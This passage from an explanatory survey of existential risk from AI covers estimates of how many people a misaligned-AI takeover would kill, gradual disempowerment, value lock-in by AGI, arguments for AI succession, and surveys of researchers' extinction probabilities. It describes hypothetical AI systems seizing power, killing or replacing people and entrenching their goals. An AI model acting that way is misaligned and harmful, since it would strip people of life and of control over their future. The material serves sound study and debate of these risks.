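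An AI that cared only slightly about keeping people alive might also do so in ways that few of them would want. Greenblatt says it might move people into shelters and then boil the oceans. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which might take about a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would use more resources than either option, though probably still less than a billionth of the total.

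Soares suggests that an AI system that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace humans with an improved copy, which he would count as killing them. He compares this to people deciding to preserve the environment. They might also remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste, and the result would no longer be wild.

Trading partners may not want people to be free either. Some might offer more for humans in a zoo, or for stored brain scans to study. An AI system could store everyone's scans and wait for an offer. Greenblatt agrees that people whose scans are never run again are dead, but he expects that a system with any motive at all to run them would do so, because it would take so few resources.

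### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and on average about 50% of people alive at the time would die. He counts it as a death if an AI system changes someone so drastically, without informed consent, that it is about as bad as dying. Turning people into computer programs does not count as death if they agree to it or would accept it on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to everyone's death within 300 years.

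He begins with industrial growth. He thinks it about 85% likely that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 80% likely that a small motive would be enough. It might not be enough if, for example, the systems were racing one another or were too impatient to wait. Multiplying the two gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that people survive industrial growth for this reason. He raises this slightly because some systems might care a lot about people, or might not want to expand quickly. He then estimates the other causes separately.

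| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including killing to keep power (assuming that growth does not cause extinction) | 5% | About 25% die on average |

Together, these give him about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

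0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

which he rounds to 50%. This is an average over very different outcomes, and does not mean that he expects a takeover to kill half of humanity.

Every number in this calculation is a guess, and Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes". One reader agreed with the general argument but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the multiplication above cuts the result from 68% to 12%. In the comments, Greenblatt later raised his own estimate of the chance that industrial growth would cause something like extinction, from 15% to perhaps 25%. Adding his original figures for the other causes would bring the total to about one in three.

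John Clark Levin (2026) argues that a takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. If the oceans began to heat up, people would fight back, and either they would stop the AI systems early or their armies, hospitals and power grids would collapse and leave them defenceless. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers. But people are scattered across the planet, unlike passengers in a crash, which is one reason RAND's researchers found extinction so hard to bring about.

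Levin gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that about 89% of people would die on average if there were a takeover. This is the answer one gets by treating the first two outcomes as the takeovers and assuming that the middle one kills half of humanity on average:

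(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89

That calculation leaves out any takeover that kills almost nobody. If 10 of the 63 percentage points came from such takeovers, the expected share would fall to about 70%. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they count different things as a takeover.

### Why one probability of doom cannot serve both

People often summarise their view of AI risk as a single "probability of doom", or p(doom). *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, for example, gives a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". Because this figure combines killing with disempowerment, the chance of being killed could be anything from almost zero to 2.6%.

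A takeover that permanently ended human control could be a total or nearly total loss for later generations even if it killed nobody. For people alive now, the loss depends heavily on how many of them die. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 20%. The chance that humanity permanently loses control is then 20%, but using Greenblatt's estimates, the chance of extinction is 5% and the average living person's chance of being killed is

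0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

or 10%. Using Levin's 89% instead, it would be about 18%. The people who survived might still lose a great deal, so 10% is not a full measure of what the living stand to lose.

In the discussion of his essay, Soares said he had not thought much about whether people might survive in an alien zoo, because this mattered little to him compared with making the whole future of the universe wonderful. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that falsely telling them they would almost certainly die would be as wrong as a climate activist claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, and suspected that on reflection people would find they cared about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

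Christiano and Greenblatt also say that the share of people killed makes little difference to their priorities, because they consider a takeover terrible however many people die. But it matters a lot to someone concerned mainly with people alive now. Greenblatt mentions that some measures might prevent deaths in failed takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover. Such measures could save many people alive now but do almost nothing for later generations.

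## Futures in which people live on but humanity loses control

Humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover or any deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary decisions to use AI could eventually leave institutions with little reason to serve people. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked.

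### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people influence them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions depend on people. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. This dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, but it is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

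In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer also earns money by working.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI could do both, and nearly every other mental task, employers would have much less reason to pay people. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to faster competitors. It would also have to pay payroll taxes and follow workplace safety rules that did not apply to software. Young people would have less reason to spend years training for work they expected AI to take over, which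 would make it still harder for people to compete.

Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. People might still be rich after that if they owned shares or received state payments, but most economic activity would serve purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

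Governments would need people less too. Some states that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not depend on taxing them, and taxes on AI companies could put other states in the same position. Automating the police and army would also free rulers from the risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with its own source of money need not stop listening to its citizens. Unlike a fully automated state, though, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

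The argument about culture is more speculative. So far, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroys every community that adopts it tends to die out with those communities. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, they could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could make even another company's model behave like Sydney. The character did little harm, and it spread mainly because people found it fascinating, so people still largely determined what spread.

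Even a healthy government may not be able to correct the economy, and voters may not be able to correct the government, because each remedy relies more heavily on another institution that AI is also weakening. Suppose wages collapse and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer needs them for revenue. They have to rely on elections to protect the payments, and the companies can spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping what voters believe, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state then regulates the media to protect voters from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear about the state.

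Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how people could lose influence. The loss would be permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense only if people also had no realistic way to regain it. That is harder to show, because people who notice they are losing influence may do something about it.

### Ownership, votes, assistants and revolt

The most obvious protection is for people to own the machines, since shareholders receive profits whether or not anyone needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that ownership does not preserve power during rapid technological change. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with a large share of the country's wealth, but lost power to entrepreneurs who understood the new industries. Many aristocratic families still stayed rich for generations, so the example is better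 evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

Most people own few shares. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A small group of humans might then keep control for a time after everyone else had lost it.

People can vote without having a job, so they might use their votes to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Giving voters more direct power might not help, since the state would then be more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions. Voters could still require human decisions in important matters. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly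 temporary, because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI might also fall behind others, so the most powerful economies would be in the countries where people had the least influence.

Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to protect people from manipulation. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their summary of LeCun's argument, everyone will have an assistant at least as smart as any AI system that tries to persuade them, and it will block these attempts the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

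Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. But an assistant can be loyal without giving its user any bargaining power. A company owner's loyal assistant might correctly advise replacing the staff, and the workers' own assistants might correctly tell them that nobody else is hiring. The workers need a joint agreement with employers and governments, which assistants might help them negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on tools for this kind of bargaining. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

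People might also revolt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe treat the public as onlookers. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

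Kulveit and colleagues think that AI surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it became a threat. This assumes that people would wait to rebel until the state had such a system, but the screenwriters went on strike long before that. However, the Luddites did not stop mechanisation. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but people could still lose.

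### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment in human history when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such a catastrophe may have no single decisive cause. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until one more shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

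She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient society might have survived the same attack.

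Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe are both slow. Society breaks down visibly under the accumulative hypothesis, but under gradual disempowerment the shops may still be stocked and the trains may still run on time.

| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited harm | People and institutions handing over their work |
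| Course | Rapid and hard to interrupt | Damage builds up until a shock | Institutions keep working but need people less |
| End | Extinction or irreversible decline | Collapse of civilisation | Humans without influence, possibly prosperous |

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Jedlička adds that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. Real blackouts also lead people to repair power grids and pass new laws.

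If the accumulative hypothesis is right, work on fraud, surveillance and power grid security can reduce existential risk, even though many researchers treat these as separate and lesser problems.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

People have often lost power and later regained it. Dictators die, and their successors want different things. Subjects rebel, foreign armies invade, and inventions shift power to new groups. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change, so that a regime or a set of values might last far longer than any before.

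The usual name for this is *lock-in*. MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes are realistic afterwards. Society may still change, but within a much narrower range.

MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

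1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI authority over automated police and armed forces, which also stop anyone from building machines that would not obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check whether the versions in use have changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court consult Madison and Hamilton in person.

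A ruler might instead avoid having a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in power. Or a regime could design its future citizens, whether biological or artificial, to approve of it, so it would not need secret police.

Outside enemies could still overthrow such a regime unless defence had become much easier than attack. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that defence may have this advantage between stars. If nobody could conquer a well-defended star system, whoever settled it first might keep it indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that had long dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition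 from aliens in roughly a billion years. A billion years is still more than 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

A more immediate difficulty is that the first step requires people to solve the alignment problem. If they could not reliably give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, they could not use the AGI to preserve their values forever. A misaligned AGI that gained power could still use the remaining steps to preserve its own goals. Lock-in therefore threatens later generations whether alignment succeeds or fails. Not every form of lock-in would be bad, though. MacAskill thinks two countries might both benefit from a treaty enforced by AGI if it kept them from going to war.

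### An example: the charter of 2060

Suppose AI systems take over nearly all paid work during the 2030s and 2040s, and governments tax the companies that own them to give every citizen a generous income. In 2060 a large majority votes for a world charter that guarantees this income for life to everyone who was alive in 2030. The charter lets AI-run agencies decide what everyone else will receive and how to use land and energy. An AGI enforces the charter and blocks any amendment.

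The voters are happy with their choice. Everyone who was alive in 2030 lives comfortably and dies of old age, the last of them around 2150. The agencies, which by then have projects of their own, start to reduce each person's share of energy by 1% a year. People object, but they have no vote that counts, no labour to withhold and no means of rebelling. Their share halves about every 70 years, and after 700 years it is

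0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or less than a thousandth of what it was. By then they have moved from relative to absolute disempowerment.

On the narrow person-affecting view, the charter was bad only insofar as it was bad for people alive at the time of the vote. It might have worried those who cared about their descendants, but it also made life more comfortable for many of the people then alive than it would otherwise have been. Although the charter killed no one, on the total view it could be one of the worst decisions in history.

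The agencies might instead leave everyone's income alone. People would still have no say over the rest of the world's resources, or over anything beyond the Earth, but they might live well for as long as the species lasted. How much was lost would then depend partly on what the agencies did with everything else. If their projects were worthless, most of humanity's potential would be gone, but if the agencies were conscious beings leading good lives, some people would hesitate to call it a loss.

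### Would humanity survive through AI successors?

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, welcomes the prospect of AI systems succeeding humans. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he thinks it is inevitable because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He added that people can choose to regard these systems as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve.

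Succession would not necessarily be good even if Sutton is right that it is inevitable. His comparison with offspring also assumes much of what is in dispute, since parents can usually expect their children to have feelings and to care about some of the same things they do.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues on moral grounds in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humans should bring about their own extinction if they can leave the planet's resources to artificial beings with much better lives. He reasons that people have a strong moral reason to make the world significantly better for those who come after them if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves. It may become possible to create such beings, because designers could choose whatever traits they wanted, including ones that would make the beings' lives much better than ours. Nobody would have to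 kill anyone, since a generation could decide not to have children.

This argument depends on something like the impersonal view, since on the narrow person-affecting view even a small harm to people alive now would count against replacement. But anyone who regrets human extinction because of the good lives it would prevent has to explain why good artificial lives would not make up for them. Some would answer that they value humanity itself, or particular human traditions, and not only total welfare.

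In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano asks which AI systems would be good successors, meaning that it would be reasonable to hand the future over to them. He separates this from the question of whether an AI system's own welfare matters. People can care about a dog's happiness without wanting dogs to run the world, and an AI system might likewise deserve kindness but do nothing worthwhile with the universe. Christiano rejects the idea that every AI system would be a good successor. He thinks the question deserves more study, partly because some unaligned systems might be good successors and easier to build than aligned ones.

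AI successors might have no experiences at all. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing and building after consciousness has disappeared, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". If welfare requires experience, such a civilisation would add nothing to the sum of welfare that matters on the total view. There is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, so people could hand over the world without knowing whether their successors would experience anything.

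Conscious successors might still have aims that few humans would consider worthwhile, such as using a galaxy's resources to copy a meaningless pattern. If this made them happy, their happiness would count under the total view, but people who also value friendship, knowledge or beauty would see an enormous waste. Gradual disempowerment seems an unreliable way to get good successors, because the systems that ended up in control would be those that had competed best for money and resources, and they might not be happy or wise.

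These doubts also affect how we judge the long-run harm of an AI takeover. Forethought's essay points out that a takeover would probably leave behind a growing civilisation of AI systems. Anyone who considers this a loss for the long-term future has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than the one humans would have built. MacAskill expects most of his readers to believe this.

Another objection is that people alive now have not agreed to be replaced. The loss that Shiller considers comparatively small could be large for somebody who wants grandchildren, and a majority vote would not obviously entitle anyone to end the species on behalf of the minority. Defenders of succession can reply that no generation is asked to approve the next one. But people can decide whether to have children and can help raise them, whereas a handful of companies could create AI successors for everyone.

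## How likely researchers think it is

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity range from less than 0.01% to more than 99%. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, about half of those who answered put it at 10% or higher. These figures are personal judgements, and many concern different outcomes over different periods.

The subject reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the leading experts who signed were independent of the industry, which makes it harder to dismiss the statement as advertising. But the statement gives no probability, so someone who thinks the chance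 of extinction is 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 90%.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. It carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

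Researchers answering the main question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A few high answers can pull a mean well above the median. For example, if five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is about 20%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, it found that 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

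In the previous survey, which AI Impacts published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median has since doubled, while the mean has hardly changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Earlier figures do not show a steady rise. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction was 5% in 2016 and 2% in a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

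In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and *superforecasters* spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events such as elections. The debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

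In 2025, the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' record is therefore a weaker reason to trust their low figure than it seemed in 2022, but the scoring does not show that the specialists' figure is right.

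The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed to AI about two-thirds of the total risk this century of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause.

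Turning these into a single figure requires a probability for each scenario. In 2025, the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, according to *Introducing LEAP*, which leaves 49% for something in between. If r is the risk in the middle case, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × r

which comes to between 4% and 8% if r is somewhere between 2% and 10%. This calculation is crude, because it combines averages and medians from different surveys. A reader of the 2025 results also argued that the institute had probably misreported the answers about the three scenarios.

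People who work on existential risk tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2019 | An "extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | None | 2% |
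| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
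| AI experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| AI experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |

### Personal estimates

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, agreed with him and personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

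Other researchers give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At the extremes, Yann LeCun said in 2024 that the risk was below 0.01%, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.9% or more.

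Paul Christiano's estimates differ widely depending on the outcome in question. In 2023, he gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but a nearly 50% chance that humanity would in some way have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but gives no number.

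Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave two estimates of the risk in June 2024. His own impression was that it was above 50%, but after taking other experts' views into account, he put it at 10 to 20%. Most people who give a number do not say whether they have adjusted it for other experts' views.

Employees of AI companies know the technology well, but they might exaggerate its power because that makes their work sound important, or play down the danger because the company pays them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade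 admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some insiders are seriously worried, but not of how many are.

### Why averaging the figures would mislead

Hubinger, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute each give a figure of 10%, but for different outcomes, so averaging the three would not produce a meaningful probability. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. AI Impacts' figure has no deadline and includes disempowerment that might kill nobody. The institute's figure assumes rapid progress and counts a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, after which more than seven billion people might still be alive.

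Less severe outcomes are much more likely. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. "AI disaster" is an accurate name for such an event, but one that kills 50 people is closer in scale to a serious train crash than to human extinction.

Some surveys ask which AI risks concern experts most, rather than how likely extinction is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Portfolio reports that in another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These findings are compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction eventually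 and still worry more about fraud or cyberattacks this year.

Deadlines matter just as much. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the risk over a century would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Few people expect the risk to stay constant, but 10% within a decade is clearly a much more alarming forecast than 10% by 2100. Deadlines also change as people repeat the numbers. Hubinger gave his estimate for "the next decade", but a summary at the top of the L.A. Times article says "this decade", which had less than half as long to run.

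The wording of a question can affect the answer more than what the respondent knows about AI. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment that asked people how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or one in 20. People who gave odds of one in some number gave a median of about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people evidently have no settled number in mind, and tiny probabilities are awkward to enter on a form designed for whole percentages.

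AI researchers' answers depend on wording too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the share who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question. The share was highest for catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI, even though the general question covers those catastrophes and others. In the 2024 survey, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the objection that asking about extinction at all encourages researchers to treat it as a serious possibility.

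The choice of respondents also has a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to go to a talk about it.

Researchers who worry about the risk may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which had a response rate of 15%, and the rate in the latest survey was only 10%. About 760 researchers in the latest survey put the risk at 10% or more. They make up 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts contacted, and nobody knows what most of the other 96% think, though it would be wrong to assume that they are all unconcerned.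 AI Impacts thinks the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found its participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which could mean that they expect more benefits, more danger, or both.

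A poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 gave broadly similar results. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, but nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be positive, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. These answers are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still expect a good outcome.

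Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence when the respondents have seen one another's answers. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was about 10%. But language models learn from human writing, including many discussions of these estimates, so the result adds almost no evidence beyond the human surveys. Human experts read the same discussions, and some may also be repeating a number that sounds respectable.

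### What a probability can mean here

A probability of extinction from AI can only be a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. An insurer can estimate that a house has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year from records of thousands of similar houses, but there are no such records for civilisations that built superintelligence. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance should find it as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

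Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, or it resembles a religious argument. This is a strong objection to treating such numbers as measurements. Hubinger gave humanity almost a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years, so survival would be consistent with his forecast, and nobody would be alive to check it if humanity died out.

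Survival would still be evidence, and it would count more heavily against some forecasts than others. Suppose someone begins equally undecided between two theories, one giving a 70% chance of extinction within three years and the other giving 1%. If everyone is still alive after three years, their confidence in the pessimistic theory should fall from 50% to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99) ≈ 0.23

or 23%. If the pessimistic theory gave only a 10% chance over ten years, surviving those ten years would reduce confidence in it from 50% to just 48%. Williams's 70% is therefore a much riskier forecast than Hubinger's 10%, but even it would escape the test if governments regulated AI or the companies slowed down, because he gave it only for the case where neither happens.

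People can also test parts of the argument separately. For example, an AI system with the goal of killing everyone with an engineered virus would have to get someone to make it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making such a virus would be like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Laboratory studies can test whether AI helps people overcome such difficulties, but not whether a future system would have that goal.

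The usual reply to Khlaaf's objection is that people who have to make decisions cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a government could spend $80 billion on a measure certain to prevent an AI catastrophe that would otherwise kill eight billion people. If it normally pays up to $1 million to save a life, preventing those deaths would be worth up to $8,000 trillion. Rejecting the measure as too expensive then amounts to acting as though the chance of the catastrophe were below

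$80 billion / $8,000 trillion = 1/100,000

This reply shows that ignoring a risk is also a bet. But someone's choice to act or not reveals only whether they are treating the probability as above or below a threshold, not what the probability is. The government might also reject the measure for another reason, such as doubting that it would work. So the reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks unscientific numbers justify doing nothing, but it does not make Hubinger's 10% more accurate.

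A probability doesn't determine what to do, either. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34% of researchers said faster AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% said slower development would.

### Why experts disagree

People might disagree about the risk because they want different things, or because they expect different things to happen. Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which reason applies, using the podcast interviews they had analysed with language models. They classified each premise in the guests' arguments as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI.

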